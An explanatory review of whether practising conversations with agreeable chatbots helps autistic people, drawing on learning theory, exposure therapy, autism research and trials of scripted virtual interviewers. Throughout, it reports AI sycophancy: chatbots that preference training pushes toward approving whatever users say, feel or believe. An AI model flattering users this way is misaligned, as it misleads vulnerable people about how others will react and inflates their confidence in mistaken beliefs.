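# Affirming Chatbots as Conversation Practice for Autistic People: Benefits, Risks and Evidence

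## Conversation practice with a chatbot: the people, the tools and the terms

Some autistic people use chatbots to practise conversations before having them with another person. The chatbot may be a program researchers built for this purpose, a general assistant such as ChatGPT, or a companion app that offers an artificial friend. Many of these systems tend to respond approvingly to whatever the user says, which makes practice comfortable but possibly misleading.

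Suppose an autistic woman wants to ask a coworker to lunch. She does not know whether to ask in person or by message, how much small talk to make first, or what to do if the answer is "maybe". The evening before, she asks a chatbot to play the coworker and tries out several versions of the invitation. She hopes to find words she is happy with, feel less nervous, and get some idea of how the coworker might react. A chatbot can help with the wording, but how well it predicts the coworker's reaction depends on how closely its replies resemble those of real coworkers.

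Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* describes Elías López, a 34-year-old autistic data analyst who works night shifts and rarely deals with colleagues. He uses Paradot, an app whose users talk with customizable avatars, to practise talking about his autism, a subject he finds hard to raise with people. He says the app is "like a training ground where I can feel safe" and has given him confidence with colleagues and friends. When he tells people he is autistic, he says, they react far differently from what he had feared. He also complains that the avatars "say 'yes' to everything".

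Real people showed López that his fears were exaggerated, but he says the avatars helped him reach the point of telling them. His case alone cannot show whether he would have managed without the app. It suggests how practice with an agreeable chatbot might help someone who is too pessimistic about how people will respond, though someone who is too optimistic might need a different kind of practice.

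### Autism and the reasons for practising

Autism is a diverse group of conditions related to brain development. WHO's *Autism* (2025) lists some degree of difficulty with social interaction and communication, along with other characteristics such as a focus on details, trouble moving from one activity to another and unusual reactions to sensations. WHO estimates that about 1 in 127 people worldwide were autistic in 2021, but estimates vary widely with the method and the population. Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism*, cite a US figure of 1 in 31 among eight-year-olds. Some autistic people live independently and others need lifelong care. Only some can rehearse with a chatbot, because the user must already be able to exchange sentences in speech or writing.

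Interviews show how autistic people experience social difficulty more clearly than a diagnostic summary does. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 autistic workers for a study of chatbot advice. All 11 had trouble getting instructions clear enough to act on, and found that coworkers and supervisors judged them for asking. Eight complained of unwritten rules, many of which they had learned by breaking them. One found it confusing that expectations changed between a meeting room and a chat at somebody's desk.

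Both the autistic worker and whoever gave the vague instruction contributed to the confusion in these accounts. In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton named this the double empathy problem, meaning that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, so neither side is solely at fault. Training only the autistic person, with or without a chatbot, addresses only half of the misunderstanding.

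Work is one of the main reasons autistic people seek conversation practice. CIPD's *Autism and neurodivergent employment needs a people-management reset* reports British government statistics for 2024–25 in which 31 percent of people whose main health condition was autism had a job, against 53 percent of all disabled people and 83 percent of non-disabled people. The figures do not separate the effect of conversation from that of, say, hiring practices or noisy offices, so they cannot be used to estimate how far better conversation would narrow the gap.

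*Social Skill Training with Large Language Models* (Yang, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) points out that expert-led training is expensive, slow and scarce for people in general. For autistic people, the shortage is worse after childhood. *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes a severe lack of programs for autistic adolescents and adults.

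Fear of being judged may also lead autistic people to practice with a chatbot. Five of the 11 workers Jang and colleagues interviewed felt they had nowhere to turn for advice on communication at work, and one had stopped asking her husband because his reactions hurt. With a chatbot, users don't risk damaging a relationship. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analyzed 3,984 social media posts by people who identified themselves as autistic, and one of them wrote of AI, "It won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly." That is a relief to the user, but it also means that the chatbot gives no sign of which replies would offend a person.

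### What social skills training involves

Social skills training is the structured teaching of conversation and other social behaviour through explanation, role-play and feedback. A trainer helping with the lunch invitation would usually begin by explaining the skill in parts: picking a quiet moment, naming a day and leaving room for a refusal. The trainer then models the skill by acting out an invitation or showing a video of one. Next, the learner practises in a role-play, perhaps several times, with the trainer or another learner as the coworker, and the trainer gives feedback on what worked and what to change. For homework, the learner uses the skill outside the session and reports back.

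The Bellack method is a widely used form of social skills training. *The Acceptability of Virtual Characters as Social Skills Trainers* (Tanaka and Nakamura, 2022) lists the four basic skills it teaches: expressing positive feelings, listening to others, making requests and expressing unpleasant feelings. The method rests on five principles from social learning theory. Modelling is learning by watching. Shaping is rewarding successive steps toward the full skill, and reinforcement is following a behaviour with something that makes it more likely to recur. Overlearning is continuing to practise a skill after first getting it right. Generalization is using a practised skill with new people, in new places or on new topics.

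Software can do much of this sequence, including the explanation, role-play and feedback. It can also set homework, but only other people can provide the reactions that make the homework informative.

Some autistic critics object that the training teaches masking, also called camouflaging, which means hiding autistic traits or imitating non-autistic behaviour to fit in. A4A Ontario's *Canada’s Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026) rejects the use of AI to replace contact between people.

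### Four kinds of tool

The oldest of the tools is the scripted virtual character, an animated figure whose designers fixed its lines and reactions in advance. Tanaka and Nakamura work on one such system, which shows users a video of a skill, tracks their behaviour as they try it and gives feedback. They argue that computer practice suits some autistic people because it is predictable, goes at the user's own pace and makes no social demands. Ordinary conversation lacks these features, so a learner who does well with the character still has more to learn.

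Purpose-built coaches replace some or all of the script with a large language model. *SocialWise* (Tang, 2026) describes a prototype in which the user picks a scenario, such as ordering food or joining a group, talks it through by text or voice, and gets immediate feedback on tone, engagement and alternative phrasing. Noora, described in Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), is narrower and drills users on one kind of reply at a time.

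General assistants such as ChatGPT have no lesson plan. The user decides whether to ask for advice, paste in a puzzling message or set up a role-play, and nobody checks whether the exercise makes sense. Autistic users have already adopted these assistants rather than wait for a specialized product.

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.ai and Paradot offer a continuing relationship with an artificial character. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* reports that the number of companion chatbots grew by 700 percent between 2022 and 2025. Their main purpose is companionship, and conversation practice is a by-product. Lynn Koegel, who leads the work on Noora, told Dolan that her team did not design it to replace a friend or open-ended conversation.

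The last three kinds now generally run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training on an enormous body of writing enables a model to continue almost any text but does not yet make it a dependable assistant, so developers train it further on people's preferences. Commonly, people compare two answers to the same message and mark the better one. A separate program learns from these choices to score new answers, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score higher.

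Training on people's preferences can make a chatbot agreeable even if nobody intends it. If people choose an answer that agrees with them a little more often than an equally good answer that corrects them, the program that scores the model's answers learns to rate agreement higher. Further training then pushes the model toward answers that score well. Approval ratings from users inside an app can have the same effect, and a company that sells companionship has little commercial reason to prevent it. Developers and users can partly change this default. Developers can train against it, and a chatbot clearly instructed to play an irritated customer can do so fairly convincingly.

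### What "affirming" means

An affirming chatbot is one that regularly approves of what the user says, feels or does. The word "affirming" covers three kinds of response that people often treat as the same, although they have very different consequences.

Suppose the woman from the earlier illustration has invited her coworker four times in two weeks, received a vague excuse each time, and tells a chatbot that she feels humiliated. A friendly, patient reply has a warm tone, which concerns only the manner of the answer. A reply that recognizes how much repeated excuses hurt acknowledges her feelings, but leaves open whether she has acted wisely. A reply that assures her she has done everything right and should ask again endorses an action, and if the advice is bad, the coworker will have to turn down a fifth invitation. A chatbot can also endorse a belief, such as her suspicion that the whole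 office has turned against her.

Ma and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they recommend that designers separate emotional validation from factual verification. Some of the autistic users whose posts they read also saw a need for this separation. One warned others against self-diagnosis by chatbot because "ChatGPT is coded to agree with you". Researchers use the term social sycophancy for a model's excessive endorsement of the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can be warm or sympathetic without being sycophantic in this sense.

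How approval varies matters as much as what is being approved. Uniform affirmation is approval given regardless of what the user says, while contingent feedback depends on what the user did. A chatbot that praises a considerate invitation and questions a pushy one gives contingent feedback, and it can be kind both times. If it praises both, the user cannot use the praise to tell them apart.

"Neurodiversity-affirming", by contrast, means accepting autistic ways of communicating as legitimate. A neurodiversity-affirming coach might treat "Lunch on Thursday at noon?" as a good invitation that needs no small talk or eye contact. The same coach could accept the woman's directness without approving of everything she does with it, and could tell her that four vague excuses probably amount to a no.

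A chatbot can also constantly agree with its user and still treat non-autistic manners as the standard. In the study by Jang and colleagues, a job coach who reviewed the chatbot's answers noticed that it tended to answer as if the user were not autistic. Ma and colleagues collected posts in which some users said they had started running every email through ChatGPT to make it acceptable, and one called the result "the ultimate masking". *NeuroBridge* (2025) criticizes most language-model tools in this area for encouraging autistic people to adapt to dominant norms, and describes a system that trains non-autistic people to understand autistic communication instead.

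### The partner and the coach

A rehearsal partner is a simulated person with whom the user practises a conversation. A coach is a system, or part of one, that comments on the user's performance instead of playing the other person. Yang and colleagues base their proposal on this distinction and call the two roles "AI Partner" and "AI Mentor". The partner may reproduce real people's misconceptions, while the mentor should stay close to expert knowledge. They were writing about learners in general, such as trainee counsellors and managers, but the distinction applies just as well to an autistic person practising small talk.

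Approval causes a different problem in each role. A partner who accepts every invitation gives the learner a misleading sample of how people respond. The learner may then form a miscalibrated social expectation, which is a consistently too high or too low estimate of how often people react in a given way. A coach who praises every attempt leaves the learner with no idea what to change. Separating the roles allows a better combination, in which the partner declines a lunch invitation and the coach explains that the invitation was fine and that people sometimes decline for reasons of their own.

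Many tools blur the roles of practice partner and coach. A general assistant can play the coworker and then review the scene, and the user may not notice the switch. Companion apps seldom provide a separate coach. Users may not separate the roles on their own, though the evidence for this is slight. When Tanaka and Nakamura asked Japanese adults from the general public to rate animated characters, those who found a character acceptable as a trainer tended to find it acceptable as a listener too (correlation 0.80). But the participants were judging the characters' appearance and had not practised with them.

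### The question, and what could answer it

Does practice with an affirming chatbot help autistic people in the conversations they want to have, or does uniform approval teach them to expect reactions that other people will not give? Direct evidence is thin. Sohn and colleagues searched for studies of generative AI in autism care up to February 2025 and found only ten that qualified, including studies of diagnosis and caregiver support. A 2026 review, *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, calls the role of conversational agents in autism intervention "speculative" at present. An answer therefore has to draw on several kinds of evidence:

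- Learning theory predicts what a person will pick up from a partner who always approves, though not how large the effect will be.
- Trials of simulated partners and coaches can show whether practice improves a measured skill, often against a waitlist control, a comparison group that gets the intervention only after the trial ends.
- Studies of generalization can show whether the improvement reaches new people, places and topics.
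- Experiments on affirming answers can show what approval causes people to think or do, but results from the general public may not hold for autistic people.
- Audits, in which researchers send prepared messages to chatbots and classify the answers, can show how often a system endorses what it should question.
- Users' own accounts can show what autistic people want from a chatbot and what worries them, but not how common an experience is.
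- Individual cases can show that a benefit or harm is possible, and rarely what caused it.
- The arguments of autistic critics bear on whether a skill is worth teaching in the first place, which no trial of its effectiveness can decide.

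## What learning theory predicts about a partner who always approves

The main worry about practising with an affirming chatbot is an argument about how people learn:

1. People learn from experience how others tend to react to them.
2. Practice conversations count as experience of this kind.
3. A partner who always approves supplies a biased sample of reactions.
4. So people who practise with such a partner come to expect more approval than they will get.

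The least disputed claim is that people learn from reactions. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (Cesarano, 2026) reviews the standard models, in which learning depends on the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what happened. An unexpectedly friendly reply raises the learner's expectation and a snub lowers it, while a fully expected reply changes nothing.

Constant approval is a nearly accurate sample of how people respond if the user's colleagues are almost always friendly, but for most people it is biased. More practice does not correct the bias, because forty approving replies are no more representative than four, though they may be more convincing. The claim that practice counts as experience is the most doubtful of the three premises, and a small calculation shows how much depends on it.

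### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a learner wants to know how often people react warmly when she starts a conversation. She guesses about half the time but is far from sure. Statisticians can write her belief as a Beta(2,2) distribution, which amounts to having seen two warm reactions and two cold ones. Each new reaction adds one to the matching count, and the rate of warm reactions she expects is the warm count divided by the total.

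She tries 40 openings on an affirming chatbot and gets 40 warm replies. Her counts become 42 warm and 2 cold, so she expects a warm reaction with probability 42/44, or about 0.95. Suppose real people react warmly 60 percent of the time. After *n* real encounters, her expectation will be, on average, (42 + 0.6*n*)/(44 + *n*), which falls to 0.70 when *n* = 112. At one encounter per working day, that takes more than five months.

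| The 40 practice replies | How the learner counts them | Expectation after practice | Real encounters needed to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warm | Like real reactions | 0.95 | 112 |
| All warm | Each as a tenth of a real reaction | 0.75 | 4 |
| All warm | Not at all | 0.50 | None |
| 24 warm, 16 cold | Like real reactions | 0.59 | None |

Giving the replies a tenth of their usual weight nearly removes the problem. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, a learner who knows that the chatbot would be warm whatever she said should ignore the replies altogether. They cannot help her tell whether real people are friendly or hostile, because she would get the same 40 replies either way.

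The learner's starting expectation matters too. Elías López, the data analyst who practised telling people about his autism, had expected much worse reactions than he got. A learner like him might begin with the equivalent of two warm reactions and eight cold ones, an expectation of 0.20. Forty warm replies at a tenth of full weight would raise it to 0.43, much closer to the true 0.60. At full weight they would raise it to 0.84, which is too high but still closer to 0.60 than his starting expectation was.

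The calculation also assumes that the learner forms a single expectation for chatbots and people, and that she never notices the change from one to the other. Research on reinforcement suggests that she might notice. Cesarano notes that behaviour rewarded every time dies out quickly once the rewards stop, whereas behaviour rewarded only occasionally persists. On that view, the false expectation could collapse after a few real refusals instead of lasting for months, but her willingness to start conversations might collapse with it.

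### Whether users see through the approval

An agreeable chatbot can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and does not want flattery. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove this for a learner who tells a chatbot her hypothesis, *h\**, and gets back examples of what she would expect to see if *h\** were true. She does not know that the chatbot chose them this way, so she treats them as independent evidence. Across many such learners, the average belief in any hypothesis does not change, so as a group they get no closer to the truth, but each grows more confident in the hypothesis she started with.

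Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 adults from the general public, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and a chatbot gave them another sequence. Only 5.9 percent of those with an unmodified chatbot found the rule, yet their average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot drew on a list of random even numbers instead, 29.5 percent found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it would be in social practice, because more people in the random group failed to give a final rating and a number puzzle involves much less emotion than a conversation.

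The proof also suggests that expectations may not always become too optimistic. A rehearsal partner who is always warm raises every user's expectations, but a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes would tell a pessimist that her colleagues probably do dislike her. Someone who uses the same assistant for role-play and advice could have their expectations pushed in both directions.

All of this requires that the learner not know how the chatbot selects its replies. People are fairly good at discounting praise they can see is indiscriminate. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) showed participants two teachers judging a child's tracings, three good and three bad. One teacher called all six great, and the other praised only the good ones. Each teacher then praised a new tracing that participants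 could not see, and 87 percent of adults trusted the selective teacher's verdict. So did 72.5 percent of four- and five-year-olds, who chose between their own tracings.

But these participants could see which of the first six tracings were bad. Someone who practises conversation because she cannot tell a good opening from a clumsy one cannot check the praise this way, and may not notice that the chatbot praises both. She could test it by deliberately saying something rude. Otherwise she has to learn from another source that it praises indiscriminately.

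Experience with chatbots may be one such source. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave members of the general public an AI adviser that favoured their initial leanings. People who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, apparently because they allowed for the amount of flattery they were used to. However, the decisions were mostly economic. Some required participants to think about what other people would do, but that is different from judging how a coworker will take an invitation.

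Wishful thinking works against such discounting. Garrett and Sharot (2014) confirmed in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* that people in general revise beliefs about their own future more readily after good news than after bad. If the learner in the example gave each real refusal half the weight of a real welcome, her expectation would never fall below 0.75, no matter how many people she met. But her expectation would also rise from 0.50 towards 0.75 if she had never used a chatbot, so lasting optimism cannot be blamed entirely on practice.

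An affirming chatbot might also lead users, by contrast, to expect conversations with people to be harder work, which is the opposite of what the argument from biased samples predicts. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), members of the general public who had talked a problem over with an affirming AI expected to need slightly more effort to be understood by a friend, partner or relative. The chatbot acted as a confidant and did not play another person, so the study did not test role-played practice.

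### Which opening works better?

Even a learner who discounts the approval perfectly can't find out from such a partner which of two openings works better. Suppose, again for illustration, that opening A, a question about a project she shares with the coworker, gets a warm reaction 80 percent of the time in real life, and opening B, a long account of her own weekend, gets one 30 percent of the time. If she tried each 20 times on people, she could expect about 16 warm reactions to A and 6 to B, and would soon drop B. If she tried each 20 times on the chatbot, she would get 20 warm reactions to each.

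Cesarano's general rule is that how much a reward teaches about a response depends on the chance of the reward with the response minus the chance without it. If the alternative to A is B, this difference is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 in real life and 1 − 1 = 0 with the chatbot. In Cesarano's model, the difference multiplies the other influences on learning, such as how promptly the reward comes and how much the learner values it. Because the difference is zero with the chatbot, faster or more heartfelt approval would not help her choose. The model is a hypothesis that has yet to be tested in autistic learners, but the principle that rewards teach little when they come regardless of the response is much older.

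Making the chatbot less friendly would not be enough to fix this. The partner in the table who was warm 24 times out of 40 gave the learner an accurate idea of how often people are warm. But if that partner gave the 16 cold replies at random, A and B would still do equally well. Asaba and colleagues found a similar distinction in a second experiment, in which both teachers praised three tracings out of six but one praised the bad ones. Adults and four-year-olds again preferred the verdict of the teacher who had praised the good work, so they were attending to what the praise was for and not just to how rare it was. A useful partner has to react to what the learner says, roughly as people would.

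### What safe practice can still do

Practice with an affirming chatbot can still help. Saying an invitation aloud twenty times should make it easier for the learner to say under pressure, even without an honest reaction. She can also find out which wording feels natural to her. *Maximizing Exposure Therapy* (Craske, Treanor and colleagues, 2014) cites research showing that people remember what they have learned better when they vary the task, which is a reason to practise several wordings instead of polishing one.

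Safe practice might also reduce anxiety, but learning theory is less encouraging here. Exposure therapy, in which people repeatedly face what they fear, is an effective treatment for anxiety disorders. According to *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, the feared situation can be real, simulated or imagined, so being artificial does not rule out a chatbot, but its guaranteed approval is a bigger obstacle.

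Craske and colleagues explain exposure therapy through inhibitory learning. A person who has learned that speaking up leads to humiliation keeps that expectation, but in therapy she acquires a second, competing one, that speaking up usually does not lead to humiliation. She learns this when she expects something bad and it does not happen, and the bigger the surprise, the more she learns. Therapists who follow this approach therefore ask clients beforehand to name a specific feared outcome, such as "they will ignore me" rather than "I will get anxious." Afterwards they ask what happened and how surprising it was.

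A learner can test a fear only if the feared outcome is possible. If she knows that the chatbot will accept her invitation, she does not expect a refusal and learns nothing when none comes. She can still use a partner who approves of everything to test fears about her own performance, such as freezing halfway through a sentence.

Guaranteed approval may also act as what Craske and colleagues call a safety signal, like a companion or a bottle of pills an anxious person keeps nearby. Safety signals relieve distress at the time, but the fear often returns without them. The evidence is mixed, since several studies found that people did just as well when they kept their safety behaviours. The general advice is still to phase them out, which here would mean moving to a partner who sometimes disapproves.

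Craske and colleagues go further and deliberately arrange occasional rejections. If a client has met only acceptance, a single rejection may bring the fear back. Experiencing a few rejections during treatment should make the next one less upsetting. Craske and colleagues say that studies in humans are only beginning to support this technique.

Surprise may not be essential to getting better. *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* followed 268 people with panic disorder and agoraphobia. They tended to expect more fear than they felt, and this gap stayed about the same over repeated exercises while their fear declined. The decline in expected fear predicted who improved, and the study concluded that people could improve without having excessive expectations of fear disproved. However, it measured how frightened patients expected to be, not whether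 they expected a particular disaster, which Craske and colleagues consider most important. Both works concern anxiety disorders in general, and neither shows how exposure works for autistic people.

### Theories of autistic learning

The predictions so far are about learners in general. Several theories propose that autistic people learn or predict differently, but they disagree about how. Most of the experiments behind these theories used shapes, sounds, touch or simple cues, so applying the theories to conversation is speculative.

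Priors are the beliefs a person holds before new evidence arrives. Pellicano and Burr (2012), in *When the world becomes 'too real'*, proposed that autistic people have weaker priors, or "hypo-priors", so past experience influences their perception less and they perceive the world more accurately. A learner with weaker priors would correct a false expectation faster. If her beliefs after practice carried a tenth of their normal weight, she would need about 11 real encounters instead of 112 to lower her expectation from 0.95 to 0.70.

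Van de Cruys and colleagues suggested in 2014 that autistic people form predictions normally but give too much weight to every prediction error. *Visual Motion Prediction and Verbal False Memory Performance in Autistic Children* describes this weighting as uniformly high and inflexible. Someone who learned this way would soon stop being too optimistic, but she might conclude far too much from the first cold reply. Practice that regularly includes cold replies could help her.

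Lawson, Rees and Friston (2014), in *An aberrant precision account of autism*, attributed the difference to precision, roughly the confidence that the brain places in sensory evidence relative to prior beliefs. In 2017, Lawson's group reported that autistic adults overestimate volatility, which is how often the rules of a situation change. According to Cesarano, the participants tended to attribute unexpected events to a change in their surroundings and learned less from them as exceptions. *Disentangling sensory precision and prior expectation of change in autism* found similarly slow updating in a touch-based task. After weeks of approval, a learner like this might take an ordinary refusal at work to mean that something there had changed.

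The evidence does not settle which of these theories is right, if any. Angeletos Chrysaitis and Seriès (2023), in *10 years of Bayesian theories of autism*, reviewed studies that compared autistic with non-autistic people, or people with more and fewer autistic traits. A slight majority found no difference in the use of priors, and many studies were too small to be reliable. The differences that did appear more often involved priors participants had learned during the experiment than priors they already held. An expectation learned from a chatbot would also be recent, so this is weak evidence that it might influence autistic users less than other users.

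Newer work on volatility is no more conclusive. *Predicting emotional valence in autism* estimated a 92.5 percent probability that autistic adults react more strongly to sudden change, just below the 95 percent threshold the researchers had set. Arthur, Vine and colleagues (2023), in *Testing predictive coding theories of autism spectrum disorder*, found no lasting difference in how autistic people used prior expectations when lifting objects. But in a task that required anticipating movement with their eyes, autistic participants had trouble adjusting how fast they learned.

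Studies in which the rules change partway through more closely resemble the move from practice to real life. *Children on the autism spectrum update their behaviour* reports that autistic children adapted to a changing environment, although most earlier studies had found that autistic people could learn which choice was usually rewarded but had difficulty switching when the odds reversed. In *Prediction learning in adults with autism and its molecular correlates*, autistic adults revised their predictions after being told that the pattern might change. They had failed to do so in an earlier experiment, but the pattern in that experiment was less reliable, so the warning may not explain the different results. Still, it would be easy to tell users plainly that a practice partner is friendlier than most people.

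Researchers have also studied whether autistic people learn too specifically. *Response* (Harris, Israeli and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2015 study in which participants learned to spot a patch of lines tilted differently from the lines around it. Autistic adults improved with standard training but, unlike non-autistic adults, did not carry the improvement over to new conditions. When the researchers mixed in trials without a target, the two groups generalized about equally well. Harris and colleagues blamed repetition and suspected that it might also make social training inflexible.

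Mercado, Church and Seccia (2016), in *Perceptual learning in autism*, disagreed. The autistic adults had found the task harder from the beginning, and harder training produces narrower learning in other people too. The more and less successful kinds of training also repeated the target equally often, so repetition could not explain the difference. *Applying perceptual learning to achieve practical changes in vision* reports that, in the general population, people trained on a wider range of images carry more of their learning over to new ones. By analogy, a chatbot that responds to every opening with the same enthusiasm is a narrow form of training for anybody, though judging tilted lines is very different from handling lunch invitations.

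### Do skills and expectations carry over together?

Over-specific learning would limit the benefits of practice, but it could also limit the harm. If a learner applies what she learns with a chatbot only to chatbots, neither her improved skill at inviting people nor her belief that everyone says yes will carry over to the office. If the skill does carry over, the belief may too.

Users could carry skills from chatbot practice into conversations with people without carrying over expectations, or the reverse, but either claim needs a reason why only one would transfer. This applies to critics who argue that chatbot practice is too artificial to teach anything but will still distort how users see other people. It also applies to defenders who claim that users will learn the skills but know not to expect the same approval from people.

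A learner can write down a sentence she has practised and use it anywhere, whatever she believes about people. Her sense of how they will react is harder to transfer deliberately, and it may depend more on her surroundings. In research on fear, *Biological and cognitive theories explaining panic disorder* notes that learning that something is safe tends to stay tied to the context where it happened, while learning that it is dangerous does not. Craske and colleagues likewise warn that a fear that has faded in a therapist's office may return elsewhere. If confidence gained from a chatbot works the same way, it may fade when the user talks to a real coworker, and a single humiliating refusal from that coworker could affect every conversation she has afterwards.

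In that case, affirming practice would improve users' sentences but do little to change what they expect from people. This would remove most of the worry about false optimism, but also some of the hoped-for relief from anxiety. Researchers could test this by asking users, before and after practice, how many of their next ten real conversation openings they expect to go well, and then counting how many do.

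## Trials of scripted virtual partners

Researchers tested simulated conversation partners with autistic people well before language models could be used for this purpose. The designers of these older systems scripted the partner's reactions in advance, so it is easy to check whether those reactions are always approving. The scripted systems also have a longer record of controlled trials, which compare people who practised with people who did not.

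The best-tested of these systems, Virtual Reality Job Interview Training (VR-JIT), trains people for job interviews. Among employed autistic young people who had received job-preparation services, about 90 percent had interviewed before getting their jobs, according to research cited in *Psychometric properties of the mock interview rating scale for autistic transition-age youth* (Smith, Sherwood and colleagues, 2023). Interviews also suit a script because most of the questions are predictable. VR-JIT's makers originally designed it for adults with mental health difficulties. Despite the name, it is a computer program that people use over the internet.

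### How the virtual interviewer works

The trainee applies for a job at Wondersmart, a fictional store, and meets Molly Porter from human resources. *Mechanism of Action for Obtaining Job Offers* lists the program's eight learning goals. Four concern what the trainee says: coming across as hardworking, easy to work with and professional, and being able to negotiate. The other four concern how the trainee says it: sharing things positively, sounding honest, sounding interested in the job and appearing comfortable.

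Trainees take online lessons on interviewing and then start a practice interview. Molly asks a prerecorded question, the trainee chooses one of several replies, and the program immediately gives feedback on the choice. Molly then continues with another recorded question or remark. At the end, the trainee receives a score from 0 to 100 based on the eight goals and can try again or move to a harder level, where Molly is less friendly.

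If Molly asks why the trainee left his last job, "My manager was useless" may be true, but it does badly on sharing things positively. "I wanted to work more with customers" does better. The trainee gets this contingent feedback within seconds. At the harder levels, Molly's cooler manner also lets him practise staying composed with someone who does not seem to like him. An affirming chatbot gives him neither this feedback nor practice with someone who seems unfriendly.

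The main limitation is that trainees choose their replies from a list. Someone may recognize a good answer but be unable to produce one under pressure, so a fair test of the program has to use interviews in which people answer in their own words.

### The first trial with autistic adults

The first trial of VR-JIT with autistic adults, published in 2014, used such a test. *Virtual Reality Job Interview Training and 6-Month Vocational Outcomes for Young Adults* (Smith, 2016) summarizes the trial and its follow-up. Smith's team randomly assigned 16 young adults to VR-JIT and 10 to a control group that continued with its usual services. The VR-JIT group practiced for about 10 hours. Before and after the training, both groups did mock interviews with professional actors, and raters who did not know who had trained scored the videos.

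The trained group improved significantly more than the control group in the mock interviews (p < 0.05). Their confidence also rose more, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). More than 90 percent of participants found the program enjoyable and easy to use.

The best source for the size of the effect is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. In *Effectiveness of Virtual/Augmented Reality–Based Therapeutic Interventions on Individuals With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Karami, Koushki and colleagues (2021) put the difference in total interview score at *g* = 0.52. Hedges' *g* measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With only 26 participants, the estimate has a standard error of 0.43, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about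 −0.3, a slight disadvantage, to 1.4, a very large benefit. Smith's own test was probably more sensitive because it compared how much each person had changed, which removes much of the variation between people.

The raters scored the same skills that the program teaches, so the trained group had in effect practiced for the test. The groups differed most in sharing things positively (0.73) and did not differ in sounding honest. The raters also scored overall rapport with the interviewer, which the program's feedback does not emphasize, and the groups differed by 0.35. This hints that the training did more than teach people to meet the scoring criteria, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that.

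Six months later, 23 of the 26 participants answered a survey about their search for work. The trained group's odds of having obtained a competitive position (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 7.82 times the other group's. With so few people, one or two different outcomes would have changed this result considerably. The result counts competitive volunteer positions as well as jobs.

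It is unclear how training might have led to these positions. According to Karami and colleagues' follow-up figures, the two groups completed about the same number of interviews (*g* = 0.08). If the trained group got more positions from the same number of interviews, they may have interviewed better, or a few of them may have been lucky. Within the trained group, people whose mock interviews improved more later completed more real ones (a correlation of 0.55), but greater motivation might explain both.

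In *Interventions for improving employment outcomes for persons with autism spectrum disorders*, Fong, Taylor and colleagues (2021) searched for controlled studies up to August 2017 and found only three that measured whether autistic people got work. One tested VR-JIT, and the other two evaluated Project SEARCH, a program of workplace internships. Fong and colleagues describe the VR-JIT result as an increase in job offers, which slightly overstates it, because the result also counted volunteer positions.

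### The school trials and the youth version

Two later randomized trials tested the training in schools. Smith and colleagues describe 85 autistic students aged 16 to 26, from six schools in Michigan, Ohio and New Jersey, who took part in one or the other. One trial used the original VR-JIT, and the other used a version revised for this age group, Virtual Interview Training for Transition-Age Youth (VIT-TAY). In both, some students used the simulator alongside the school's usual preparation for work, and the others had only the usual preparation. This is a fairer comparison than one with people who get no help.

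The developers revised VR-JIT after asking 45 people to review it, including 24 autistic young people and four employed autistic adults. The rest were parents, teachers and employers. On the reviewers' advice, the developers dropped negotiation and added three skills: sharing strengths, past experiences and limitations. They also renamed most of the other skills, changing "sounding honest" to "being honest" and "sounding professional" to "being professional". The new names put less emphasis on giving the right impression, although the students were still learning what employers want to hear.

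Smith and colleagues used a mock interview of about 15 minutes, which raters scored from video without knowing which group the student was in. The score seems useful, because in the trial of the youth version, students who scored higher after the training period were more likely to find competitive employment later, with a correlation of 0.31. This correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in employment, so other factors mostly determined who got a job. The other school trial did not collect employment data at follow-up.

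Herlitasari, Fajariani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Exploring Vocational Training Interventions for Adults With Autism Spectrum Disorders*, reviewed work-related training more broadly and also reported gains in interview skills among autistic people of this age. The amount of training and the outcomes varied widely between the studies they reviewed, and few studies reported whether the skills generalized.

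In the school trials, Smith and colleagues trained the research assistants who conducted the mock interviews to play a friendly hiring manager. Students may have practised with an interviewer who became less friendly, but the mock interviews did not show whether that practice had prepared them for a less friendly manager.

SIMmersion LLC licenses both versions commercially. The researcher who led the trial of the youth version also mentored the leader of the other school trial. The evidence for VR-JIT would be stronger if a team with no connection to the program had repeated the trials. These ties do not mean the results are wrong, and masking the raters guards against some kinds of bias.

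### A virtual trainer for everyday situations

Interviews are unusual conversations because one person asks nearly all the questions and both know the person answering is being judged. In *The Validation of Automated Social Skills Training*, Tanaka, Saga and colleagues (2023) tested a system that covers more ordinary situations, such as making a request or turning one down. An animated character named Rei explains why the skill matters, then plays the other person in a short role-play. The program picks Rei's next line by looking for keywords in what the user said. If it finds none, it uses the keyword closest in meaning.

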